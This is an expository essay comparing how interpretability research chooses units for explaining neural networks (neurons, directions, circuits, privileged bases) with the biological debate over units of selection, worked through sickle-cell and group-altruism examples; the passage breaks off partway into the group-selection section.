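# Choosing the unit of analysis for explaining neural network behaviour

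## The parts into which a network can be divided

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training process, rather than an engineer, sets the weights by adjusting them example by example until the network performs its task well. The trained network often works without anyone knowing how. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain how a trained network produces its outputs by studying its internal workings.

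When an explanation describes a network in terms of its parts, the kind of part it uses is its unit of analysis. Researchers have used neurons, directions in activation space, features, circuits, and smaller networks cut out of the whole. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that approaches within the field differ in which unit they use. According to *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), a researcher has to choose a unit before the analysis can start, and the analysis will fail if it assumes the wrong basic units.

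It is not always clear whether an assumption about a network's parts can be wrong. Some choices between descriptions are like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, where neither scale is the true one. Evolutionary biologists have argued since the 1960s over a similar question, whether natural selection acts on genes, organisms or groups, and their arguments supply tests that can also be applied to networks.

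### How a layer computes

Most networks consist of layers, each of which turns one vector (a list of numbers) into another. Each neuron in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, usually adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function, the nonlinearity. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, if a ReLU neuron has weights 2 and −1 and no bias, the inputs 3 and 4 give a sum of 2 and an output of 2, while the inputs 1 and 4 give a sum of −2 and an output of 0. A neuron's output is called its activation, and the vector of all the outputs in a layer is also called an activation. Without biases, a layer with weight matrix W₁, which has one row per neuron, computes h = ReLU(W₁x) from its input x, and the next layer, with weights W₂, takes h as its input.

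Without the nonlinearity, a single layer could replace any stack of layers. Two layers, for example, would compute W₂W₁x, and W₂W₁ is a single matrix.

Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their structure in terms of the residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which is the stream's initial value. The layers come in pairs, an attention layer followed by an MLP (a layer of ordinary neurons with a nonlinearity). Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back through another linear map. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. A last matrix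 turns the final sum into a score for every possible next token.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads in parallel. A head moves information between tokens. It computes how much weight the current token should give to each earlier one, averages their transformed vectors with those weights, and adds the output to the current token's stream. Textbooks usually present this as one operation, which stacks the heads' results r₁, r₂, … into a long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that if the matrix is split into one block per head, the product equals a sum, W¹r₁ + W²r₂ + …, in which each head makes a separate contribution.

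### Neurons, directions, features, circuits, subnetworks

The neuron is the most obvious candidate for a unit, and sometimes it works well. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and found, in an early layer, a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. When they optimised an image to excite one of these neurons, the image filled with curves. When they slowly rotated a picture of a curve, one neuron stopped responding as its neighbour in the family started. They also set weights by hand to detect curves, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things, so they cannot be explained this simply.

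A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's coordinates, treated as one variable: d = αh₁ + βh₂ + …, with the same α and β on every input. A neuron is the special case where all weights but one are zero. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) gives the example of word vectors, where one direction might separate singular from plural and another male from female. Neither direction has to coincide with a single coordinate. Several directions together span a subspace, which can also serve as a unit.

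A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents, usually as a direction. An example is "contains a wheel". Researchers also use the word in other ways. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it applied to neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary and nodes of circuits, and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Olah considered several definitions and was not satisfied with any of them. Defining a feature as a property that people can put into words excludes anything the network has learned that people have no concept for. If any function of the input counts, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". Olah preferred to describe features as the independent units into which a representation decomposes, which assumes that such units exist.

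*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) clears up part of the confusion with a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the neuron or direction, and the content is what it represents, such as a curve or a wheel. Two researchers can agree that a network represents wheels but disagree about which neuron or direction represents them. This is hard to settle by inspection because a network may store more features than it has dimensions (superposition). The usual tool for finding these features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

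A circuit is a subgraph of the network (a set of parts and the connections between them) that carries out one task. In InceptionV1, the curve detectors get their input mainly from simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation form a 5-by-5 grid, and Olah and colleagues found that the strong positive weights lie along a curve. In later layers, circuits combine wheel and window detectors into a car detector.

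A subnetwork is the part of a network that remains after removing everything a task does not need. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how researchers in the late 1980s pruned small networks until they could interpret the remainder by hand. Later methods learn a mask that assigns a zero or a one to each neuron or head, and keep only those assigned a one. A more recent proposal splits the weights into parameter components, which add up to the original weights and are each meant to implement one mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) argues for working on weights because they, together with the nonlinearities, implement the network's mechanisms, whereas activations are only what those mechanisms operate on.

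### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

A neuron can track curves perfectly and still have no influence on the output. To find out whether a part matters, researchers intervene on it. Ablation removes the part, or replaces its activation with an uninformative value: zero in a zero ablation, the average over many inputs in a mean ablation. Activation patching copies the part's activation from one run of the network into another. Suppose a language model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", and "The key to the cabinet" with "is". One records what a certain attention head outputs on the singular sentence, runs the model on the plural sentence, and substitutes the recorded output for the head's own. If the probability of "are" drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the head carries information about grammatical number. The difference, 0.6, is the head's indirect effect. In the notation of Mueller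 and colleagues,

IE = m(V = v | x) − m(do(V = v′) | x),

where m is the quantity of interest, V the part, v its natural value on the input x, v′ the substitute, and "do" marks that the experimenter has forced the value.

These experiments have known weaknesses. The choice of replacement value v′ affects which parts appear important. Other heads sometimes compensate when one head is missing, so an ablation can make an important head look unimportant. The experiment is also uninformative for some units. All the information in the model passes through each full layer, so patching a whole layer from a second input yields the output for that input, whatever the layer does.

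Faithfulness measures a whole explanation by how closely the proposed circuit or set of features, run on its own, reproduces what the full network does. In an earlier version of the survey, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) warn that researchers use the word in two conflicting senses. In the first, a faithful circuit includes the parts that hurt the network's performance as well as those that help, while in the second it includes only the parts that help. A circuit that does better at the task than the full network is therefore faithful only in the second sense.

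### Rotating a hidden layer

A small example shows how a choice of unit can be arbitrary in one network and not in another. Take two layers with no nonlinearity, so that the network computes W₂W₁x. Now rotate the middle layer: multiply its activations by a rotation matrix R, and let the next layer undo the rotation with the inverse matrix R⁻¹. Since

W₂W₁ = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁),

the output is the same for every input. But every neuron in the middle has changed. If the first neuron used to stand for "plural", it may now hold a blend of "plural" and "past tense". No experiment on inputs and outputs can tell the two networks apart, and any intervention on the one has an exact counterpart in the other. To ask which axes are the real ones is to ask for a fact that does not exist.

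The argument fails if there is a ReLU between the layers. Suppose the weighted sums in a layer of two neurons are h = (1, −1), and R is a rotation by 45 degrees. Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the rotation turns into (0.71, 0.71). Because the order matters, the next layer can no longer undo the rotation. Applying R⁻¹ to (1.41, 0) gives (1, −1), but the next layer in the original network would have received (1, 0). ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which singles out the neurons' own axes. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis.

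One can still reorder the neurons, or double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, without changing the function the network computes. The order is arbitrary in practice too. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) reports that a layer trained twice from different starting points often learns essentially the same features, assigned to different neurons. Some nonlinearities also don't privilege the neurons. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) constructs nonlinearities that commute with rotation, and a network built from them has axes as arbitrary as those in the linear case.

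The algebra shows that the axes affect what a layer can compute. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) tested whether they also affect the activations that training produces. Bird trained small image-reconstruction networks in which the nonlinearity acted along rotated axes instead of along the neurons, then measured how many activation vectors fell inside a narrow cone as the cone swept round. Before training, the vectors hardly clustered at all. After training, they clustered around the axes on which the nonlinearity acted, not around the neuron axes. Bird deliberately removed other influences that might favour one set of axes, so the experiment isolates the effect of the nonlinearity, but the networks were small and the result does not measure how strong that effect is in a large model.

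Some parts of a transformer have a privileged basis and others do not. The neurons of an MLP have one because they apply a nonlinearity. The residual stream has none of its own because layers reach it only through linear maps. Elhage and colleagues therefore concluded in 2021 that one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) carried out this rotation on a model with 200 million parameters, after simplifying one normalisation step that depends slightly on the axes. The loss changed by less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

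Yet the same kind of model did favour certain axes. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates took extreme values on some inputs, which would hardly ever happen if the model had spread its information over random directions. When the researchers forced the stream and the layers to use different axes throughout training, the models learned just as well, so the preference looks like a side effect the network does not need. They tentatively attributed it to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient and so depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored.

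*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) has since shown this dependence directly in another part of the transformer. An attention head decides where to attend using two weight matrices that matter only through their product, so both can be rotated together without changing what the head computes. Singh trained pairs of transformers that started as the same function and differed only by such rotations. Under plain gradient descent, the pairs stayed matched. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their products differed by 56 per cent. This makes it much more plausible that Adam causes the extreme coordinates in the residual stream, though it does not prove it. It also means that the same choice of axes can be arbitrary when explaining what a finished network computes but not when explaining how training produced it.

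A privileged axis is not necessarily meaningful. Olah compares neurons to bytes in a computer's memory. Programmers tend to store one thing per byte because processors operate on bytes, and training tends to line features up with neurons because nonlinearities operate on neurons. Still, many neurons remain unreadable. The ReLU example shows that the neuron axes are a fact about the network, but an explanation in terms of neurons may still be a poor one. The extreme coordinates in the residual stream show that an axis can stand out even when the model can do without it.

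### Substantive and conventional choices

The two halves of the rotation example illustrate a general distinction between substantive and conventional choices of unit. A choice is substantive if some fact about the network could show one of the units to be right or wrong, and conventional if the descriptions agree on every fact and differ only in convenience. Convenience can matter a great deal. Whether to stack the outputs of attention heads or add them up is purely conventional because the numbers are identical, but the stacked form is quicker to compute and the sum is far easier to understand.

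Statements in the field about the unit of analysis often leave open whether they describe networks or recommend a way to think about them. In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that "features are the fundamental unit of neural networks," the first of three claims they described as deliberately speculative. They meant the claims both as empirical statements about networks and as advice on how it is useful to think about them, and the advice could be good even if the empirical statements turned out to be false. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) still defines the feature as the fundamental unit of a network's representations.

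Mueller and colleagues come closer to treating the choice as practical. They judge a unit, which they call a mediator because it stands between input and output, by four criteria. No unit does best on all four, which are sparsity (how little of the network the explanation needs), generality (how wide a range of inputs it covers), selectivity (how well it isolates the behaviour in question) and faithfulness.

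| Unit | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | Few of them, so quick to search | Mixes many things together; hard to interpret |
| Neuron or attention head | One can list and test each in turn; sometimes good enough for editing a model | Often polysemantic; large models have very many neurons |
| Direction or subspace that does not follow the neuron axes | Fine-grained, easier to interpret, allows precise control | Infinitely many candidates; finding them usually takes an extra trained model, which may pick up things the network does not use |

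The survey concludes that the best unit depends on one's goals. It recommends starting from learned directions to explain a behaviour without a prior guess about how it works, and using subspaces of several dimensions to check a definite hypothesis. A whole layer may be enough to find a place where one can edit the model. The 2024 version of the survey also assumes that there is a fact about which level of abstraction is correct, although its advice makes the choice sound like a matter of convention. It says that a complete and faithful circuit requires the correct level, "where meaningful units of computation are actually represented". Sharkey and colleagues make the same assumption when they ask how to carve a network "at its joints", and they argue that dividing it into neurons, heads and layers does not do this.

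The evidence so far does not settle which of these attitudes is right. The survey cites work in which learned directions reached higher faithfulness than neurons while using fewer parts. This shows that directions give a more compact account of the behaviours studied, but it does not show that the network computes with them.

Two descriptions can also differ because they answer different questions, in which case they don't compete. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a cash register, following the neuroscientist David Marr. One can say that the register adds, that it adds decimal digits from the right and carries, or that certain gears or circuits turn the digits over. All three statements can be true of the same machine, and which one to give depends on what the listener wants to know. But the claims that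 the register works in decimal and that it works in binary are rival answers to one question, which opening the machine would settle.

Calling a choice conventional is therefore a strong claim. The rotated linear network meets the standard because algebra guarantees the same output on every input. Two explanations of a real network rarely have such a guarantee. They may agree on every test run so far but disagree on one that nobody has thought of. The choice between them is then substantive, and it looks conventional only because nobody has run the right experiment.

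## The sickle-cell gene and the dispute over what selection acts on

Biologists can describe natural selection by counting organisms or by counting copies of genes, and in many cases the two counts predict the same evolution. They have long disagreed about whether any fact determines, in those cases, if selection acts on organisms or on genes. The sickle-cell gene is a useful case because the arithmetic is short and hardly anyone disputes it.

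Every person has two copies of the gene for one part of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The gene comes in variants called alleles. The A allele produces normal haemoglobin, and the S allele produces an altered form. People with two S alleles (SS) have sickle-cell anaemia, a serious and often fatal disease. People with one of each (AS) usually stay healthy and resist malaria better than people with two A alleles (AA), so they survive best where malaria is common. Geneticists call this heterozygote superiority, because an organism with two different alleles of a gene is a heterozygote.

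Suppose the chance of surviving to have children is 0.9 for AA, 1.0 for AS and 0.2 for SS. These numbers, the fitnesses of the three genotypes, are invented for the example. Let p be the share of A among all copies of the gene, and q = 1 − p the share of S. If people choose partners without regard to this gene, the genotypes AA, AS and SS occur among newborns in the proportions p², 2pq and q², which geneticists call Hardy–Weinberg proportions. A copy of either allele then has an A as its partner with probability p and an S with probability q, so the average fitnesses of the two alleles are

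w_A = 0.9p + 1.0q and w_S = 1.0p + 0.2q.

The share of S in the next generation is

q′ = q·w_S / (p·w_A + q·w_S),

and S spreads whenever w_S is larger than w_A. If S makes up 1 per cent of the copies, w_S is 0.992 and w_A is 0.901, so S becomes more common. Nearly every S copy then sits next to an A and protects its carrier. At 30 per cent, many S copies sit next to another S. Then w_S is 0.76 and w_A is 0.93, and S falls to about 26 per cent in one generation. The two averages are equal when 0.1p = 0.8q, which gives q = 1/9. There both alleles have an average fitness of 0.911, and the share of S stops changing.

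### Selection described gene by gene

In 1966 the biologist George Williams argued that the allele is the unit of selection. In a sexually reproducing species, a body lasts one lifetime and reproduction breaks up its combination of alleles, whereas copies of a single allele can persist for a very long time. Richard Dawkins developed the idea in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) and *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). This work led to the claim that biologists can describe any process of selection, or almost any, as competition between alleles.

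The sickle-cell case seems to support the claim. The formula for q′ contains only the shares of the alleles and their average fitnesses, and it gives the right answer in every generation. Someone who knew w_A and w_S could track the S allele without referring to individual people.

Elliott Sober, a philosopher, and Richard Lewontin, a geneticist, objected in 1982 that these averages do not describe what causes the change. Suppose there are 8,100 newborns at the equilibrium: 6,400 AA, 1,600 AS and 100 SS. Of these, 5,760, 1,600 and 20 survive. The share of AS rises from 19.8 per cent at birth to 21.7 per cent among the survivors, and four out of five SS children die, so selection is clearly at work. But 91.1 per cent of the A copies survive, and so do 91.1 per cent of the S copies. Someone who looked only at these two averages would conclude that there was no selection. On this view, the averages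 correctly record the result of selection, but the causes are differences between genotypes.

The objection succeeds against a description that treats 0.911 as a fixed property of each allele. Suppose chance raises the frequency of S from 11.1 to 15 per cent. If both alleles simply had a fitness of 0.911, S would have no tendency to return to 11.1 per cent. The genotype fitnesses predict that it will fall to 14.5 per cent in the next generation and keep falling towards 1/9, because more S copies are now paired with each other. Robert Brandon and Frederik Nijhout argued in 2006 that genic accounts fail once chance is taken into account, and an account that uses a fixed average does fail in this way. A gene-level description has to let an allele's fitness depend on how common the allele is, because that determines how often it is paired with another copy of itself.

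A second part of the objection is weaker. It requires a cause to raise the chance of its effect in at least some circumstances and lower it in none. The S allele does not meet this condition, because it raises survival from 0.9 to 1.0 when paired with an A allele but lowers it from 1.0 to 0.2 when paired with another S. Waters (1991), in *Tempered Realism about the Force of Selection*, rejects the requirement with good reason. A dark moth is hard to see on sooty bark and easy to see on pale bark, and its colour affects whether birds eat it in both places. If a change of surroundings can reverse the effect of an organism's trait, it is unclear why it could not also reverse the effect of an allele.

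### The other allele as part of the environment

Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher based their 1988 reply on this point. For any one allele, they argued, the other allele in the pair is part of the environment, just as the bark is part of the moth's environment. Lloyd (2005), in *Why the Gene Will Not Return*, describes their procedure before criticising it. The procedure is to sort all copies of the gene into those whose partner is an A and those whose partner is an S, and compare the alleles within each group. The result for the 8,100 newborns is as follows.

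| Partner | Copies of A, at birth and surviving | Copies of S, at birth and surviving |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12,800 → 11,520 (90%) | 1,600 → 1,600 (100%) |
| S | 1,600 → 1,600 (100%) | 200 → 40 (20%) |
| Either | 14,400 → 13,120 (91.1%) | 1,800 → 1,640 (91.1%) |

Within each environment, an allele has a constant effect. S does better than A where the partner is an A, and much worse where the partner is an S. Selection also reappears at the equilibrium. Eight ninths of the copies of each allele are in the environment where S has an advantage of 0.1, and one ninth are in the environment where it has a disadvantage of 0.8. Weighted by these shares, the two effects cancel exactly, so the totals in the last row agree.

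Sterelny and Kitcher therefore answer the bookkeeping objection by tracing the problem to averaging over different environments. An ecologist who averaged the survival of dark moths over sooty and pale woods would have the same problem, even though moths were not the wrong unit. A description in terms of alleles can also report how an allele fares in each environment separately.

The percentages in the first two rows, however, are just the fitnesses of the three genotypes, with the value for AS written twice. The older description treats these fitnesses as facts about pairs of alleles, while the new one treats them as facts about one allele when it is paired with another. It is hard to see what could show that one of these descriptions is right, because both make the same prediction about every copy.

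In 1990, Kitcher, Sterelny and Waters concluded that once biologists see that several descriptions of selection are equally adequate, they can stop "quibbling about the real unit of selection". Their position, genic pluralism, holds that biologists can correctly describe the same selection process at different levels, and that the gene is always, or almost always, one of those levels. Waters argued against the assumption that every selection process has a single correct account of which forces operate and at which level each acts.

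Sterelny and Kitcher sometimes also wrote that the higher-level "targets of selection" in their opponents' accounts do not exist. Pluralism does not support this claim, because if a description in terms of organisms is as good as one in terms of alleles, the organisms are as real as the alleles.

### Replicators, interactors and four questions

Part of the dispute disappears once we separate two roles that the word "gene" used to cover. Dawkins introduced the terms "replicator", for anything that is copied, and "vehicle", for the body that houses replicators and helps preserve them. The philosopher David Hull revised both terms in 1980. He defined a replicator as an entity that passes on its structure directly when it is copied, and he replaced "vehicle" with "interactor", an entity that interacts as a whole with its environment in a way that makes some replicators leave more copies than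 others. In the sickle-cell case, the alleles are the replicators and people are the interactors, because the whole person catches malaria or becomes anaemic.

Hull preferred "interactor" to "vehicle" because a gene can play this role too. The t-allele is a gene variant in the house mouse. In males with one t-allele and one normal allele, more than 80 per cent of the sperm carry t, instead of the usual half. The t-allele gains this advantage over the normal allele inside a single body, so it is both a replicator and an interactor. The word "vehicle" does not fit it, because a vehicle is something that carries genes.

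The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd divides the problem further, into four questions that biologists have discussed under the single name "units of selection". Her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), explains them at length.

| Question | What it asks | Answer for the sickle-cell gene |
|---|---|---|
| Interactor | Whose dealings with the environment make some replicators more successful than others? | The person |
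| Replicator | What passes on its structure directly? | The allele, or a longer stretch of DNA inherited in one piece |
| Beneficiary | Who or what profits in the long run? | For Dawkins, the line of allele copies, since people die |
| Manifestor of adaptation | At what level do the resulting adaptations appear? | The person, if any product of selection counts as an adaptation |

The fourth answer carries a condition because biologists use "adaptation" in two senses. The weaker sense covers any trait that results from selection, while the stronger covers only traits that selection has shaped to do a job well, as an engineer might. The encyclopedia gives moths and finches as examples. Dark peppered moths became more common when soot darkened the trees. Dark moths had existed before, so selection changed only their numbers, and their dark wings are adaptations only in the weaker sense. Darwin's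 finches evolved new beak shapes suited to particular foods, so their beaks are adaptations in both senses.

Two biologists can agree on every number in the sickle-cell example and still give different answers about what selection acts on. One says it acts on people, because malaria kills people, not alleles. The other says it acts on alleles, because in a thousand years the people will be gone and copies of the alleles may remain. Both can be right, because the first is answering the interactor question and the second the beneficiary question. Further observation of the population would not help them, since they already agree about it.

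Dawkins's dispute with the defenders of group selection, the idea that selection can act between whole groups of organisms, was partly about definitions. He accepted that biologists could argue about the level at which selection was most effective, which he called a factual dispute. But his own point in *Replicators and Vehicles* (1982) was about "what we ought to mean when we talk about a unit of selection". By his definition, a unit of selection has to be a replicator. Groups and organisms are not replicators, so they don't qualify however strongly selection acts on them. This did not answer opponents who were asking about interactors.

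Genic pluralists and Lloyd do disagree about what counts as an interactor. Sterelny, Kitcher and Waters proposed that an allele is itself an interactor if the other allele at its locus is counted as part of its environment. Lloyd fairly objects that Sterelny and Kitcher support this claim partly with arguments from Dawkins, which concern replicators and beneficiaries and are not relevant to whether alleles are interactors.

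### Where the genic model gets its numbers

Lloyd's own argument against the pluralists is that their models are derivative. To fill in the table above, one has to find the fitnesses of AA, AS and SS by observing how people with each pair of alleles fare. The genic model is these results under new names. It adds no cause that the genotype model lacked, so Lloyd does not consider it an alternative account of the causes.

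The renaming looks trivial for the sickle-cell gene because biologists already know that the partner allele matters. In general, to build a genic model, they have to find out which parts of an allele's surroundings affect its success. Those surroundings include the partner allele, the other genes in the cell, the carrier's sex and size, and the other organisms the carrier interacts with.

Lewontin and Leslie Dunn faced this problem with the t-allele around 1960. The distorted inheritance favoured the allele, but males with two copies were sterile. The allele was less common in wild mice than they would expect from these two effects. They knew that house mice tend to breed in small groups, so they looked for an effect there and found that groups died out when all their males were sterile. Waters showed how to restate the finding gene by gene, by dividing each allele's environment according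 to the allele it is paired with, the sex of its carrier and the kind of group the carrier lives in. Each division corresponds to a level at which Lewontin and Dunn had already found selection.

The pluralists also borrowed their methods for drawing such divisions. Sterelny and Kitcher suggested a statistical test called screening off, which Brandon had proposed as a way to identify interactors. If a bird sees only a moth's colour, for example, the colour screens off the genes, because once we know the colour, knowing the genes doesn't help us predict the moth's risk of being eaten. Waters suggested adapting a criterion of Lloyd's own. Biologists disagree about which method is best, so anyone who adopts one takes a side in the debate about interactors that pluralism was supposed to make unnecessary.

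This argument shows that biologists still have to ask about interactors. They can rephrase the question as one about which environments of an allele matter, but they can still get the answer wrong. A model of the t-allele that left out the breeding groups would predict too many t-alleles, whether biologists described it in terms of interactors or environments.

The argument is weaker against the claim that both descriptions are true. Geneticists worked out the genotype fitnesses first, but that does not by itself make the genic version false, just as a temperature measured in Fahrenheit is still correct after conversion to Celsius. Lloyd would reply that converting a temperature does not produce a second one, and that the pluralists had promised genic causes in their own right.

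### When allele frequencies are not enough

Lloyd credits Lewontin with a further argument, about prediction. The formulas for w_A and w_S weight each environment by p or q, which is correct only if alleles pair at random.

Suppose a plant has a gene with the same three fitnesses, and a gardener sows 800 seeds of a pure AA strain and 100 of a pure SS strain. One ninth of the alleles are S, as in the human population at equilibrium, but every S is paired with another S. 720 of the AA plants and 20 of the SS plants survive. The share of S drops from 11.1 per cent to 2.7 per cent in one generation, although the formula predicts no change. The two populations change differently despite having the same allele frequencies and genotype fitnesses, so predicting the change also requires knowing how the alleles are paired.

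Lloyd, Lewontin and Feldman (2008), in *The Generational Cycle of State Spaces and Adequate Genetical Representation*, work through a related case with no selection at all. Let x, y and z be the shares of AA, AS and SS in a plant that always fertilises itself. An AA or SS plant has only offspring like itself, while the offspring of an AS plant are a quarter AA, half AS and a quarter SS. Therefore

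x′ = x + y/4, y′ = y/2, z′ = z + y/4.

The share of the A allele is x + y/2, and substituting the new values shows that it never changes. The share of heterozygotes, however, halves in every generation, from 19.8 per cent to 9.9 and then to about 5. Someone who recorded only allele frequencies would therefore see no change, even though the population was separating into two pure strains.

Sometimes even the genotypes of individuals are not enough to determine fitness. If the number of offspring depends on how well the two parents' genotypes match, fitness is a property of the mating pair. Walter Bodmer studied this case in 1965 and found no simple way to write the equations for selection in terms of gene frequencies.

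These cases refute the view that allele frequencies and one fitness for each allele are always enough to predict evolution, but not Sterelny and Kitcher's more careful version, which keeps track of each allele's partner. Using that version, we would record that every S copy in the gardener's plot has an S partner, and we would predict the drop correctly. But counting the S copies that have an S partner also tells us how many SS plants there are, so the genic description succeeds here by including the genotypes.

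Predictions from genotypes also depend on information about alleles. The quarters and halves in the equations are correct only if an AS plant puts each allele into half of its pollen and egg cells. The equivalent assumption is false for a mouse with a t-allele, and Lloyd accepts that a model containing only genotypes is inadequate for this reason. Lewontin's argument therefore shows that predicting over several generations requires both genotypes and alleles, not that the genotype is the true unit and the allele a substitute.

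### One set of causes, two boundaries

Waters replied to Lloyd in 2005 that borrowing information does not make the genic model derivative, because the facts about each level are available to both models. On his account, the two models "parse" the same causes differently. The genotype model treats the pair of alleles as the thing selected, while the genic model treats each allele in the pair as part of the other's environment.

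Lloyd, Dunn and colleagues (2005), in *Pluralism without Genic Causes?*, answered that this concedes most of what was at issue. Both sides now accept that the two models of the sickle-cell gene represent the same causal structure. A strong pluralism would need more, such as two models that both predicted the frequency of S correctly even though the fitness of an A next to an S differed from that of an S next to an A. Such models would describe different causal processes, but in the sickle-cell case the two fitnesses are the same.

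Lloyd and colleagues argue that the older description is still preferable because it leads to discoveries. Williams had advised biologists not to look for selection above the gene unless gene-level explanations proved inadequate, and many treated this advice as a law. The researchers who found influences at higher levels were those who looked for them. This is a serious point about research practice, but it concerns which description is more useful. Waters grants that practical considerations favour the models with several levels.

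For the sickle-cell gene, the choice of where to draw the boundary is conventional, provided that the genic description includes the partner alleles. An A and an S allele in the same person survive or die together, and each then has the same chance of reaching a child, so a single fitness value for the person covers both. In a male mouse with one t-allele, however, that allele gets into more than 80 per cent of the sperm and its partner into fewer than 20 per cent. A single fitness value for the mouse cannot express this difference, so a biologist explaining why t-alleles spread has to describe competition between the two alleles, even if they would prefer to describe selection among mice.

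## Altruism in groups and three tests for a choice of unit

Biologists also disagree about whether selection acts on organisms or on groups of organisms. For the sickle-cell gene, the rival descriptions divided up the same causes differently. With groups, there may be a further cause, because a group's make-up may affect how many offspring its members have.

The usual example is altruism. Biologists call a behaviour altruistic if it lowers the fitness (number of offspring) of the organism that performs it and raises the fitness of others. Altruists leave fewer offspring than selfish members of the same group, so it is hard to see how selection among organisms could favour them. Darwin suggested that groups with many altruists might outdo groups with few.

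Suppose 200 organisms live in two groups of 100, with 80 altruists in group 1 and 20 in group 2. Every organism leaves 10 offspring, minus 1 if it is an altruist, plus 5 times the share of altruists in its group. Let z be 1 for an altruist and 0 for a selfish organism, and let Z be the group's share of altruists. Then fitness is

w = 10 − z + 5Z.

If offspring take after their parents, one generation looks like this.

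| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring per altruist | 13 | 10 | 12.4 |
| Offspring per selfish organism | 14 | 11 | 11.6 |
| Altruists, parents and offspring | 80 → 1,040 | 20 → 200 | 100 → 1,240 |
| Selfish, parents and offspring | 20 → 280 | 80 → 880 | 100 → 1,160 |
| Share of altruists | 80% → 78.8% | 20% → 18.5% | 50% → 51.7% |

The proportion of altruists falls within each group but rises in the population as a whole. This happens because most of the altruists are in group 1, which leaves 1,320 offspring, compared with 1,080 for group 2.

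### Two ways to divide the change

In 1970 George Price showed that selection changes the average of a trait by the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which is fitness divided by average fitness. We can compute the covariance between a trait and fitness by multiplying each organism's deviation from the average trait by its deviation from the average fitness, then averaging the products. Average fitness here is 12. Altruists are 0.5 above average in z and, taken together, 0.4 above average in fitness, while selfish organisms are below average by the same amounts. The covariance between z and fitness is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and dividing by 12 gives the rise of 1.7 percentage points.

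Two years later Price split the covariance for a population that lives in groups. Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, compares this split with a later rival. Price's version is

Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, Z) + the average covariance of w and z within groups,

where W is a group's average fitness. Group 1 has an average fitness of 13.2 and group 2 of 10.8, so they lie 1.2 above and below the mean in fitness and 0.3 above and below it in Z. The between-group term is 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. Inside each group an altruist leaves one offspring fewer than a selfish neighbour, and the variance of z is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the within-group term is −0.16. Price and the biologist William Hamilton took the between-group term to be the effect of group selection and the within-group term to be the effect of individual selection.

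The rival method, contextual analysis, comes from the social sciences. Lorraine Heisler and John Damuth brought it into biology in 1987. It treats the make-up of the group as a trait of each member, and asks how fitness depends on an organism's own type when the group's make-up is held constant, and the other way round. The two answers are the coefficients β₁ and β₂ of a regression of w on z and Z. In this example they are −1 and 5, the numbers in the fitness rule. The covariance is then

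Cov(w, z) = β₁Var(z) + β₂Var(Z) = (−1 × 0.25) + (5 × 0.09) = −0.25 + 0.45.

Both methods arrive at 0.2, but Price's equation puts group selection at 0.36 and contextual analysis puts it at 0.45. The difference of 0.09 comes from how they classify the fitness that altruists lose. Most altruists live in group 1, so most of this loss falls on that group and lowers its average. Price's equation includes the loss in the between-group term because it affects the difference between the groups. Contextual analysis counts it as individual selection because each organism loses fitness through its own behaviour.

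Each figure is correct for a different imagined population, so the two conflict only if someone calls both "the amount of group selection". If the members of each group shared their offspring equally, everyone in group 1 would leave 13.2 offspring and everyone in group 2 would leave 10.8. The covariance would be 0.36, and altruists would rise to 53 per cent. If altruists lost no offspring by helping their group, everyone in group 1 would leave 14 and everyone in group 2 would leave 11. The covariance would then be 0.45, and altruists would rise to 53.6 per cent.

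### A trait that does nothing for the group

Now keep the groups and replace altruism with a trait that helps only its carrier, such as running speed. Carriers leave 12 offspring and the others 10, whatever group they live in:

w = 10 + 2z.

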